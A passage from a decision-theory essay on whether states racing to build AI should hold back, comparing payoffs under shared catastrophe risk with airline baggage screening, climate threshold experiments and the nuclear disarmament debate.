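The right-hand sides are smaller than before because a state enjoys its private gain only if it races and the catastrophe doesn't happen. The 94 replaces 100 because a state that has been left behind is already at −6 and has only 94 further to fall. For restraint to be best, the marginal risk multiplied by the fall from the restrained position to the catastrophe must exceed the private gain multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. With independent dangers of 10 per cent, the comparisons are 10 against 3.6 and about 8.5 against 4.9, so restraint still dominates, by a slightly larger margin than before. The other three patterns also produce the same games as before.

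The two versions give different results when the danger is very high. If the dangers are again independent and the states keep their winnings even in a catastrophe, restraint is dominant when each project's risk is between about 6.4 and 93.6 per cent. Above that range, a racing rival makes the catastrophe so likely that a state's own project adds less than 6 percentage points to the risk, which is too little to outweigh the private gain. If the catastrophe takes the winnings, restraint is dominant at every risk above 6 per cent and below 100 per cent. The argument that a state may as well race because catastrophe is coming anyway is therefore sound only if racing still brings a gain when the catastrophe happens.

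In the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, restraint is at least as good as racing against every choice by the rival only if a race by either side makes catastrophe certain. At any lower probability, a state whose rival is racing does better to race too, because the second racer adds no risk. In a comment on the post, a reader proposes a "Doomsday" game in which everyone suffers the same enormous loss if anybody strikes. The post's author replies that restraint weakly dominates in that game, because it is better if the other side also refrains and makes no difference if it doesn't.

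The post's threshold for restraint against a restrained rival comes from the version in which catastrophe replaces the prize. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once the probability of doom exceeds 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because a state is in no danger of losing the race if its rival holds back. The author concludes that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The two conditions give the same result, since making defeat worse raises the probability of doom needed to justify restraint only when the rival is racing.

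Many real disasters would fall between the two versions because they take time to arrive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, but the firms keep what they earned before it. Conitzer's tenants likewise enjoy their candles until the fire starts. The longer a party expects to benefit from racing before a disaster, the closer its position is to the version in which it keeps its winnings.

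### More than two parties

Now suppose that several parties can race, each project carries an independent 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the private gain from racing is 6 however many others race. If *k* rivals race, the chance that none of them causes the catastrophe is 0.9^*k*. Our project adds risk only in those cases, because the catastrophe can happen only once. Racing therefore raises the total risk by 0.1 × 0.9^*k*, or by *q*(1 − *q*)^*k* if each project carries a risk of *q*.

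| Rivals racing | Risk they create | Risk our racing adds | Best choice if winnings are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 points | Hold back |
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0 points | Hold back |
| 2 | 19.0% | 8.1 points | Hold back |
| 3 | 27.1% | 7.3 points | Hold back |
| 4 | 34.4% | 6.6 points | Hold back |
| 5 | 41.0% | 5.9 points | Race |

With a loss of 100, restraint is a party's best choice when up to four rivals race, but not when five do. Restraint is therefore dominant for every party in a group of five, where each has only four rivals, but for none in a group of six. All six holding back is still an equilibrium, but so is all six racing, which carries a combined risk of 47 per cent. The six are in something like an assurance game, even though no party has become more reckless and no project more dangerous.

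Making each project more dangerous does little to strengthen the argument for restraint. If each project carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, restraint is best against up to five racing rivals. At 50 per cent, it is best against no more than three, because a few such projects already make catastrophe so likely that another adds little risk. Against six racing rivals, restraint is not best at any level of risk per project. A further project would then add at most about 5.7 percentage points to the total risk, which happens when each project carries a risk of one in seven. Only a larger loss or a smaller private gain could make restraint best against six.

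All this holds if the parties keep their winnings after a catastrophe. If they lose them, the number of rivals doesn't change whether restraint is best. Suppose that each racing project has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a party scores −6 if it holds back while others race, 0 if it races, and −100 if there is a catastrophe. If another project causes a catastrophe, we score −100 whatever we chose, so our choice matters only when all the other projects turn out to be harmless. In those cases, racing has an expected score of −10, which is 4 points worse than the −6 from restraint. Additional racing rivals make it less likely that our choice will matter, so they shrink the expected advantage of restraint from 3.6 points against one rival to about 2.4 against five, but they never reverse it.

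Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, describe a similar effect in a standard model of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. A person will pay more for a given reduction if the risk is high to begin with. Economists call this the "dead-anyway effect". Money is worth less to people who probably won't live to spend it, so they give it up more readily. A state whose rivals are racing has the same reason to care less about its private gain. But its restraint also reduces the risk by less, and when the dangers are independent the two effects cancel exactly.

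Under the other patterns, adding parties makes restraint less likely to be best. If one racer is enough to create the danger, restraint is best only while nobody else races. Once one party races, the others lose their reason for restraint, and this is more likely when there are more parties. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies computer systems whose reliability depends on the efforts of several people. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the result, so systems become less reliable as the group grows and is more likely to include somebody with a low ratio. If the danger appears only once some fixed number of parties race, our racing adds risk only when the others are exactly one short of that number, so restraint is best only in that case. This is the same pivotal column that appeared when members of a group had to decide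 whether to pay for a shared benefit.

### How bad the catastrophe must be

The loss needed to make restraint dominant depends on the probabilities of catastrophe, so an advocate of restraint who argues from the size of the loss still relies on those probabilities, which are hard to estimate. With independent dangers of 10 per cent, racing is dominant if the loss is below 40. Between 40 and about 67, each side does best by matching its rival's choice, which makes an assurance game. Above about 67, roughly 17 times the prize for winning alone, restraint is dominant. With independent dangers of 2 per cent, the loss has to exceed about 306 for restraint to be dominant.

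Restraint is best against every choice by the rival if a state's own racing would add some risk in each case and the loss from catastrophe is large enough. Someone who believes the catastrophe would mean human extinction, and that extinction is thousands of times worse than losing the race, needs only a very small added risk. But if one racer is enough to create the full risk, a state can't reduce it by holding back when the rival races. If there is danger only when both race, a state adds no risk by racing against a restrained rival. In these two cases, no loss is large enough to make restraint best against that rival. Heckathorn makes the same distinction in the theory of collective action. Raising the value of a shared good can turn a prisoner's dilemma into the privileged game, where nobody has a reason to defect, while changing how contributions combine to produce the good can turn it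 into an assurance game.

A large loss can also favor racing if people mistakenly attach it to falling behind instead of to the shared catastrophe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that acceleration is the only equilibrium in AI development, partly because actors see falling behind as a certain and immediate catastrophe and the dangers of the race as merely probable and further off. If being left behind really were as bad as the shared catastrophe, at −100, the private gain from racing against a racing rival would be 100. Restraint would then be better only if racing added more than 100 percentage points of risk, which is impossible. This is a good argument for racing against a rival that races, but it gives no reason to race against one that holds back. On its own, it therefore produces an assurance game, in which mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

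### When the added risk is known only as a range

Nobody can measure the marginal risk of a technology that doesn't exist yet, so a careful official may give only a range. Suppose the dangers are independent and each project's risk is between 7 and 15 per cent. Against a racing rival, the expected payoff is then between −21 and −13 from restraint and between about −28 and −13.5 from racing. These ranges overlap, so comparing them isn't enough to tell which choice is better.

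But the overlap comes from comparing restraint in a dangerous world with racing in a safer one. The true figure is the same for both options, whatever it is. Restraint is better by about 0.5 at 7 per cent and by about 6.8 at 15 per cent, and it is better everywhere in between. It is also better throughout the range if the rival holds back. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) covers both ways of comparing options. Interval dominance compares the ranges of the two expected payoffs, while maximality ranks one option above another if its expected payoff is higher under every probability considered. Maximality suits the two conditions better because they depend on the difference that racing makes, and an official can be sure enough of that difference while being very unsure how dangerous the world is.

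The choice is harder when the range of estimates spans the threshold. Suppose the rival is racing and has created a 10 per cent risk, and our racing would add between 2 and 12 percentage points. Restraint has an expected payoff of −16, and racing has one between −12 and −22. Maximality doesn't rank either option above the other. A more cautious rule, which the same paper calls Γ-maximin, chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest, and so recommends restraint. Because racing is better on some of the admissible estimates, an official who follows this rule can't rely on dominance and needs a separate reason for giving the worst estimate so much weight.

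The range can also be too narrow. Restraint is best at every estimate between 7 and 15 per cent because the dangers are assumed to be independent. If the official admits the possibility of a shared flaw, the marginal risk of racing when the rival also races may be close to zero, and research into how dangerous a single project is will not raise it. An advocate of restraint would do better to find out whether a second project fails for the same reasons as the first.

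The two sides may also disagree about the risks, because each acts on its own estimates and people often think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose each state puts its own project's risk at 2 per cent and the other's at 10. Each calculates that racing would add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if its rival holds back and 1.8 if its rival races, so each concludes that racing is dominant. If both projects in fact carry a risk of 10 per cent, each state ends up with an expected payoff of −19, in a game where holding back was the dominant choice. Grace's comparison with eating sand depends on people knowing that eating sand is bad for them, and she allows that those who make decisions about AI may be committed to a mistaken view of whether building AI would be good for them.

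The mistake also doesn't have to be on both sides. If one state really is more careful, it has a weaker self-interested reason for restraint. If its own project carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's carries a 10 per cent risk, racing is dominant for the careful state and restraint is dominant for the reckless one.

### Cautious choosers

If the payoffs are utilities in the strict sense, they already reflect a state's attitude to risk. But people often fill in payoff tables with amounts of money, territory or lives, and then ask what a risk-averse state should do. A state is risk-averse if it would rather have the average result of a gamble for certain than take the gamble.

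Caution favours restraint against a restrained rival, but not necessarily against a racing one. If racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state facing a restrained rival can have 0 for certain or a gamble worth −6 on average, and no risk-averse state would take the gamble. Against a racing rival, neither choice is safe. Holding back lowers the chance of catastrophe from 19 to 10 per cent, but it also lowers the state's payoff by 6 because the state is left behind. If the catastrophe happens anyway, the state is at −106 instead of −100, so restraint makes the worst result less likely but more severe.

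Insurance economists have studied this problem as self-protection, which means paying to make a loss less likely but not smaller. According to Courbage and colleagues, Dionne and Eeckhoudt found in 1985 that more risk-averse people do not always spend more on self-protection. For one simple kind of utility function, they spend more if the initial probability of the loss is below one half and less if it is above. Later work found that the threshold depends on the person's preferences.

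The probabilities in the two states' race are well below one half, and moderate caution strengthens the case for restraint, but extreme caution reverses it. Under a standard formula, in which aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth, restraint remains the better reply to a racing rival until the state is so risk-averse that it would accept a certain loss of more than 93 to avoid a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 100. Few governments can be that cautious; a state indifferent to risk would accept a certain loss of only 50. If the catastrophe wipes out the winnings, the reversal never happens, because the worst result is −100 whichever option the state chooses, and restraint makes that result less likely.

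*The Tragedy of Productivity* reaches the opposite conclusion, that risk aversion intensifies the race, because risk-averse actors will put avoiding the certain loss of falling behind ahead of avoiding a catastrophe that is only probable. That reverses the usual meaning of risk aversion. A risk-averse person accepts a certain loss, such as an insurance premium, to avoid the chance of a much larger one. Someone who accepts a greater risk of catastrophe to escape a smaller, certain loss is seeking risk. Governments may well behave that way, particularly if the certain loss comes before the next election, but risk aversion would not explain it.

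Someone who considers only the worst case will always pick a dominant option, provided that the cases are the rival's choices and the payoffs include the risk. With independent dangers of 10 per cent, the worst payoff is −16 for restraint and −19 for racing, so they choose restraint. Where neither option dominates, assuming the worst can favour either option. If one racer is enough to create the full danger, it favours racing, whose worst payoff is −10, compared with −16 for restraint. If there is danger only when both race, it favours restraint, whose worst payoff is −6, compared with −10 for racing. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world is positive-sum?* (2026) finds something similar in a game where each player's spending on protection also protects the other. Players who assume that the other will contribute nothing spend more than players in equilibrium,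 who expect some help.

If the cases are final outcomes, a side that chooses by the worst case races, because its worst outcome is −100 if it races and −106 if it shows restraint. This rule leaves out the marginal risk, as the outcome-by-outcome comparison did.

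## What do the economics of shared protection and laboratory experiments show?

Economists would treat restraint as a form of protection, because a party gives something up now to reduce a loss it may suffer later. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller if it happens. A householder protects herself by replacing faulty wiring and insures herself by keeping her papers in a fireproof safe.

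In an isolated house, it may not matter whether she buys the safe or the new wiring, as long as her expected loss falls by the same amount. In a terrace, the choice matters to the neighbours, because the safe protects only her own papers, while the new wiring also makes a fire less likely to spread next door. The neighbours don't pay for that benefit, so she may leave the old wiring in place even when replacing it would be worth the money to the terrace as a whole.

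Restraint by one of two rival states is self-protection, and it lowers the risk for both. Shelters and food stores are self-insurance, which reduces a state's own loss but can make the danger worse. Suppose each side's racing carries an independent 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100. Racing brings a state a private gain of 4 if its rival holds back and 6 if its rival races. It adds 10 percentage points of risk in the first case and 9 in the second, so the added expected loss is 10 or 9, and restraint is dominant. If one state then builds shelters that cut its own loss to 30, its added expected loss from racing falls to 3 or 2.7, and racing becomes dominant for that state. Its rival still stands to lose 100, and now faces a danger that the sheltered state previously had reason not to create.

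### Airlines, computers and neighbours

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked when parties will pay for protection if one party's carelessness can harm another. Their main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. A bomb can reach a plane in a bag checked in by its own airline or transferred from the other, and there isn't time to examine transferred bags again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta in a bag that nobody inspected when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London.

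Let *c* be the cost of screening and *L* the loss from a bomb. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability *p* of losing a plane to one of its own bags, and a probability *q* of passing on a bag that destroys the other airline's plane. If the other airline screens, screening removes all the danger, so it is worth paying for when *c* is less than *pL*. If the other airline doesn't screen, a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway, and a plane can explode only once. Screening then makes a difference only when no transferred bomb goes off, which has probability 1 − *q*, so it is worth paying for when *c* is less than *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. This limit is the lower of the two, so screening is dominant when *c* is below it.

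In Kunreuther and Heal's worked case, *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.1, the loss is 1,000 and screening costs 185. The expected payoffs, leaving out the airline's ordinary income, are these:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | −185 | −285 |
| Don't screen | −200 | −280 |

Each airline should do whatever the other does. They are in an assurance game, and the cost of screening is what puts them there. With the same risks and the same loss, other costs would produce other games:

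| Cost of screening | Best reply if the other screens | Best reply if it doesn't | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | screen | screen | Restraint dominates |
| 180 to 200 | screen | don't screen | Assurance game |
| 200 to 280 | don't screen | don't screen | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 280 | don't screen | don't screen | No dilemma: both prefer no screening |

Small policies can have large effects near these boundaries. At a cost of 185, a fine of just over 5 for not screening would make screening dominant, and if both airlines then screened, neither would pay the fine. Kunreuther and Heal also consider making each airline liable for the damage its bags do elsewhere. An airline would then screen at any cost below (*p* + *q*)*L*, or 300. They doubt that this would work well in practice, because it can be very hard to establish whose bag was responsible, as it was after Lockerbie,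 when it took forensic experts many months.

Liability would have such a large effect because each bomb in this model destroys only one airline's plane. A careless airline creates a 20 per cent risk for itself and a 10 per cent risk for the other, and it has no selfish reason to care about the other's risk. In a shared catastrophe, each accident harms both parties, and restraint is dominant if *c* < *p*(1 − *p*)*L*, as it was for two states with independent dangers. With the airlines' numbers, the limit on *c* falls from 180 to 160, so restraint is dominant over a narrower range of costs than in the baggage model, even though each accident does more harm.

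The difference grows with the number of parties. If there are ten airlines and the other nine don't screen, the tenth should still screen at any cost below 180.9, a slightly higher limit than with two airlines. Extra airlines hardly matter, since a bomb that explodes on one plane can't explode on another. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with a network where a virus on any unprotected computer can infect all the rest. If nine other computers are unprotected, the owner of the tenth should pay for protection only if it costs less than 200 × 0.9⁹, or about 77. As the network grows, that limit falls towards zero, so any positive cost eventually becomes too high for protection to be dominant. They call the virus a public bad and the bomb a private one. A catastrophe that strikes everyone is like the virus in this respect, and the incentive for restraint similarly fell as more rivals raced.

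Fires are somewhere in between. The insurance agent for Heal's apartment building told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above with smoke and flames and two below with water from the hoses. A resident deciding whether to install a sprinkler therefore has to think about only a few neighbours, however tall the building is.

Other people's carelessness weakens the reason to be careful with baggage, but it can strengthen the reason to get vaccinated. Suppose people can catch a disease only from one another and the vaccine always works. A person has no reason to get vaccinated if everyone else has been vaccinated, but a strong reason if hardly anyone has. Each person's best reply is the opposite of what the others do, as in the game of chicken, and Kunreuther and Heal expect some people to get vaccinated and others not to, even if they all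 face the same costs and risks.

### How one careful party can tip the rest

When care by some makes care more worthwhile for others, a few parties can move everyone from one equilibrium to another. Economists call this tipping. Suppose five people own computers on a network where viruses spread to every machine, with the same *p*, *q* and *L* as before, and each would have to pay 150 for protection. The most that protection is worth to an owner depends on how many of the other four are unprotected:

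| Other owners unprotected | Most that protection is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 162 |
| 3 | 146 |
| 4 | 131 |

If none of the five owners has protection, each values it at 131 and won't pay the price of 150. If one owner has it, the others value it at 146, which is still too little. If two have it, the remaining three each value it at 162 and buy it. A government could therefore protect the whole network by subsidising two owners. It could then withdraw the subsidy, because protection is worth 200 to an owner when all the others have it. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* similarly argues that once everyone in an apartment building has a sprinkler, or every airline screens baggage, nobody has a reason to stop.

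Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the theory to parties that differ, and give conditions for both tipping and cascades, in which one party's change of choice leads another to follow, and so on. Suppose protection would cost the five owners 120, 140, 150, 170 and 190. The owner with a cost of 120 buys it even if nobody else does. That raises the value of protection for each of the others to 146, so the owner with a cost of 140 buys it too, then the one with a cost of 150, and so on until all five have it. If the lowest cost were 135 instead, nobody would buy first.

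Only the first of the five owners to act in this cascade has a dominant option. One-sided restraint can therefore spread to parties for whom it was not dominant, provided at least one party has a strong enough reason of its own to begin. A cascade also needs the others to see that the first party has changed its choice and to have time to change theirs before the loss occurs, but the model leaves out both requirements.

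### Known and unknown thresholds

Climate economists have studied a catastrophe that strikes all countries if their combined emissions pass a threshold. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), argues that countries only have to coordinate when they know where the threshold is and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. In that case, he writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", because a country that abandoned the effort would bring the disaster on itself.

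Suppose ten countries can each make up to two cuts in emissions. Each cut costs the country that makes it 5, and the catastrophe would cost every country 50. Everyone knows it takes ten cuts in total to prevent it. If nine countries have made one cut each, the tenth can save 5 by refusing but will then lose 50, so it should cut. If the others have made none, the tenth can't reach ten alone, so anything it spends is wasted. Every country making one cut is therefore an equilibrium, and so is no country making any, much as in an assurance game.

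Now suppose nobody knows how many cuts are needed, and every number from 1 to 19 is equally likely, so the average is still ten. Each cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5.3 percentage points (1/19), which is worth about 2.6 to the country that makes it and about 26 to the ten countries together. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned the problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Since a cut costs 5, no country should make one, whatever the others do, yet all ten would be better off if each made one.

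Less uncertainty doesn't have this effect. If the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be any number from 8 to 12, each cut in that range lowers the risk by 20 percentage points and is worth 10 to the country that makes it. Countries that have already made most of the cuts then have good reason to make the rest. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of cuts needed has fewer than ten equally likely values, but every country is better off doing nothing if it has more than ten.

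By contrast, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be need not weaken a country's reason to cut. If the catastrophe would cost each country either 20 or 80, with equal probability, the average loss is still 50, so a country whose cut would complete the ten has more than enough reason to make it.

An unknown threshold can, however, make some restraint better than none whatever the others do. Suppose the number of cuts needed is again anywhere from 1 to 19, but each country would lose more than 95 in a catastrophe instead of 50. Every cut then reduces the risk, and a country's first cut is worth more than 5 whatever the others do, so making at least that cut dominates making none. When everyone knows that ten cuts are needed, no loss is large enough to produce this result, because a single cut achieves nothing if the others have made none.

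### Threshold games in the laboratory

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with real money and a known threshold. Six players started with 40 euros each and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 euros, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all the money they had left. If every player had paid 2 euros in each round, the group would have met the target and each player would have kept 20 euros.

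When the chance of losing everything was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. The news agency IPS reported that people started by paying 2 or even 4 euros a round, but some then stopped, hoping others would make up the difference. Milinski told the agency that all the groups should have succeeded. When the chance of loss was 50 or 10 per cent, groups generally missed the target.

How foolish those failures are depends on the risk. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps, on average, 4 euros at a 90 per cent risk, 20 at 50 per cent and 36 at 10 per cent. If the group meets the target through equal payments, each player keeps 20 euros. Meeting the target therefore leaves players much better off on average at a 90 per cent risk, but worse off at 10 per cent. At 50 per cent the averages are equal, so a group that gives up has made no obvious mistake unless its members dislike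 risk. The experiment gives clear evidence of a failure to cooperate only at the highest risk.

Even at that risk, whether paying is the best choice depends on what the others pay. A player whose group is 20 euros short keeps 20 by paying the missing money, but an average of only 4 by holding on to all 40. If the other five pay nothing, a player's entire 40 euros would not reach the target, so it is better to keep the money, even though it will probably be lost. A player who stops paying because the others seem unreliable may be making a reasonable guess.

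Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested known and unknown thresholds in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made success "virtually assured", even if the size of the loss was uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. Before paying, players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount. Their payments were closely related to their proposals and pledges when the threshold was known, but when it was unknown, they pledged less than they had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged.

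Both experiments include a known threshold, but only half of Milinski's high-risk groups succeeded, while most of Barrett and Dannenberg's did. The proposals and pledges may explain part of the difference, since players have less reason to pay when they can't tell what the others intend. *Reducing strategic uncertainty increases group protection in collective risk social dilemmas* (2025) fits that explanation. It reports, as its title indicates, that groups protect themselves more when their members are less uncertain about one another's choices.

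Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested the predicted dividing line by varying the amount of uncertainty. Behaviour changed sharply around the line. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the collapse in cooperation in the first experiment, which might have happened because people cooperate less under any kind of uncertainty. There is no obvious reason why confusion alone would have a large effect at that particular point.

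*On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes an older explanation for such failures. In experiments, people who share a resource of unknown size tend to overestimate it and take too much, perhaps because they are optimistic or because a wide range of possible sizes makes them imagine a larger average. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that the incentive to free-ride is enough to cause these failures without any such bias. In the 2015 experiment, which used a version of Milinski's game, an unknown threshold did the most harm when players didn't even know how likely each value was. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

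According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks countries will have an incentive to do too little about climate change unless uncertainty about the threshold falls almost to zero, and he thinks it never will. That conclusion depends on the sizes of the costs and losses as well as on the science, because countries can cooperate under more uncertainty when the catastrophe would be worse. The experiments can't determine how much uncertainty would stop real countries from cooperating, because the researchers chose the payoffs that set that limit.

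According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski is convinced that such games correctly represent the basic interaction at climate conferences, even though the real situation is much more complex. They may well represent how people respond to one another's contributions. But a player who loses 40 euros is otherwise unharmed, so it's unclear whether a government facing ruin would take the same chances.

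### Certain losses and random losses

In the threshold games, players paid towards a target. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with a simpler choice that is closer to the race between two states. The researchers paired 520 people, mostly undergraduates, at random, and each pair played ten rounds together. In each round, each player decided whether to spend 12 talers, an invented currency, on protection. An accident caused by either player struck both.

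In one version, the losses were certain. Each player lost 10 talers if exactly one of them skipped protection, and 16 if both did. These are the resulting payoffs:

| | Partner pays for protection | Partner skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −12 | −22 |
| Skip | −10 | −16 |

In a single round, each player does better by skipping protection, whatever the other does, but both do better if both pay for it than if both skip it. In the other versions, the losses were random but averaged nearly the same. A player who skipped protection had a 20, 40 or 60 per cent chance of causing an accident, which cost each player 50, 25 or 19 talers respectively.

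When losses were certain, players paid for protection 57 per cent of the time. When losses were random, they paid 31 per cent of the time if they could see their partner's choice, and 35 per cent if they saw only the results. An earlier experiment also found less cooperation when payoffs were random. The researchers suggested that people learn to cooperate more slowly when cooperation isn't reliably rewarded.

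People bought protection more often when accidents were more likely. They bought it in 26 per cent of decisions when the chance of an accident was 20 per cent, in 31 per cent when it was 40, and in 41 per cent when it was 60, although only the increases at the highest probability were statistically clear. Expected payoffs don't explain this pattern. If the partner buys protection, buying it too saves an average of 10 talers at the two lower probabilities and 11.4 at the highest. If the partner doesn't, the average saving falls from 8 talers to 6 and then to about 4.6 as accidents become more likely, because the partner is more likely to cause an accident anyway. Protection costs more than it saves in all these cases, and it is especially poor value at the highest probability when the partner doesn't buy it.

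Players seem to have reacted to accidents when they happened. Among those who had skipped protection while their partner paid, an accident raised the odds of paying in the next round by 67 per cent, if they could see their partner's choice. If both had skipped it, an accident raised the odds by 48 per cent. A player who skipped protection and escaped without a loss had less reason to feel that anything was wrong. This is worrying for a rare catastrophe, because people who learn from accidents will see few of them, and a disaster that ends the game leaves no later round in which to apply the lesson. In the experiment, no single loss ruined a player, since each started every set of ten rounds with 300 talers and could recover in the next round. The researchers thought risk aversion might matter more in games with small probabilities and very large losses, which they left for later work.

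A high rate of protection also doesn't show that protection was the better choice. Players who paid may have hoped to persuade their partner to pay in later rounds. When losses were certain, payment fell sharply in the last two rounds of the later games, when players had little or no chance left to influence their partner. Some may have cared about their partner's result, or failed to notice that skipping protection was the dominant strategy. The money at stake was also small. Ten talers were worth a dollar, and only one randomly chosen pair in each session received its winnings from the game. The experiment is good evidence of how people react to a shared risk, but it doesn't show whether restraint is in a government's interest.

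Levati and Morone (2009) found that risk need not weaken cooperation. In their experiments, people contributed to a public good whose value was uncertain. The uncertainty did not reduce contributions when contributing still produced some overall gain in the worst case. The effect Kunreuther and colleagues found may therefore depend on their players often paying for protection that turned out to make no difference.

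Changes in a player's position during a race may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players develop less safely when they fall behind, in a setting where each player bears its own risk. If falling behind also leads people to take risks that others share, a rival's lead could make them less careful even when their own racing adds just as much danger as before.

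### Decisions made by groups

Governments and companies rarely leave such choices to one person. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2009), Gong, Baron and Kunreuther had 202 people play a similar game, either as individuals against individuals or in groups of three against other groups. Group members shared their result equally. Protection cost 45 talers, and an accident cost 100. If both sides paid for protection, neither faced any risk. If only one side paid, it had a 20 per cent chance of an accident and the other side had a 40 per cent chance. If neither paid, each had a 52 per cent chance. Skipping protection again gave a better average payoff whatever the other side did. A second version of the game replaced the risks with fixed losses equal to the average losses in the first.

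The groups and the individuals responded to chance in opposite ways. These are the percentages of decisions in which they paid for protection:

| | Certain losses | Random losses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 78% | 22% |
| Groups of three | 32% | 52% |

Earlier studies had usually found that groups cooperate less than individuals, and the results agree when losses were certain. When losses were random, groups unexpectedly cooperated more than individuals. The effect was large, but the samples were small, with only 22 individuals and 16 groups playing when losses were certain.

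Recordings of the discussions suggest why this happened. When losses were certain, half of the groups had a member who worked out that skipping protection was dominant and showed the others the numbers, compared with 17 per cent when losses were random. Members who suggested skipping protection also met more resistance when there was a chance of a large loss. Of the 30 groups recorded in that version, 11 rejected the suggestion at least once, and 59 per cent of the rejections were about risk, as when someone said they would rather have the safer bet.

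Gong and colleagues suggested that members might fear guilt and blame if they talked their group into a gamble and the gamble failed, or might feel pressure to look cooperative in front of one another. In a follow-up, *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?* (2013), two further studies found support for the first explanation but none for the second. Groups also expected more cooperation from other groups than individuals expected from other individuals.

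If blame is the explanation, a group's caution depends on what its members expect to be blamed for. In the experiment, they could be blamed for an accident, and no enemy could exploit their caution later. A cabinet may be blamed more for holding back and falling behind its rival than for racing and adding a few percentage points to a risk that most voters never see. One person may also make the decision for everyone else. Pavel Atanasov's *Cautious defection* (2016) reports that people who represent a group take less risk than individuals but also cooperate less, so the caution that led Gong's groups to pay for protection may not have the same effect on a head of government.

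## What did the argument come to in the debate over unilateral nuclear disarmament?

In the race between two states, each state's racing either added to the danger or left it unchanged. People disagree about whether a country's nuclear weapons raise or lower the danger. The weapons can cause a war through an accident or a panicked first strike, but they can also prevent one by deterring an attack. If they prevent more wars than they cause, the marginal risk of arming is negative, and a country that disarms makes the shared catastrophe more likely.

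Disarming may also expose a country to a disaster that its rival would not share. During the Cold War, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would dominate an unarmed West, an outcome from which the Soviet Union stood to gain. Such domination is an extreme form of being left behind in a race, and reducing the risk of it is part of the private gain from arming.

In the 1980s, several philosophers debated whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Because the Soviet Union was already armed, they only had to ask whether restraint is the better reply to a rival that races, which is one of the two conditions for strategic dominance. Most of them also counted harm to everyone, so their conclusions about what the United States ought to do were not always about what was best for the United States.

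### Red or dead

The popular version of the question was whether it is better to be "red" or dead. McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, points out that no policy offers this choice, because a policy only changes how likely domination and war are. Some invented probabilities show why the ranking is not enough:

| | Nuclear war | Domination | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | 10% | 2% | 88% |
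| Disarm | 2% | 40% | 58% |

Suppose war has a value of −100 and domination has a value of −10. Keeping the weapons then has an expected value of −10.2 and disarming has −6, so the country should disarm. If domination has a value of −30, the expected values are −10.6 and −14, and the country should keep its weapons. It is better to be red than dead in both cases, but with these probabilities, disarming is the better choice only if domination is less than about 21 per cent as bad as war.

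The probabilities matter just as much. If domination costs 10 but disarming lowers the chance of war only from 10 to 9 per cent, disarming has an expected payoff of −13, and the country should stay armed. Even someone who would rather be dead than red could favour disarming. If domination would cost 150, but disarming raised its probability only from 2 to 7 per cent while cutting the chance of war to 2 per cent, the expected payoff would be −12.5 for disarming and −13 for staying armed.

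None of this supports disarmament if disarming makes war more likely. Suppose a country without weapons faces a 12 per cent chance of war and a 40 per cent chance of domination, and both risks are higher than they would be with weapons. It should keep its weapons whichever disaster it thinks is worse, unless disarming has some other large benefit.

McMahan himself argues without putting numbers on the losses. He holds that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and no other bad effects outweigh the benefit. This principle does not apply to the table, where disarming raises the chance of domination by 38 percentage points and lowers the chance of war by only 8. Disarming can still have the higher expected payoff there, but knowing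 whether it does requires an estimate of how much worse war is than domination.

### A ratio of fifteen to one

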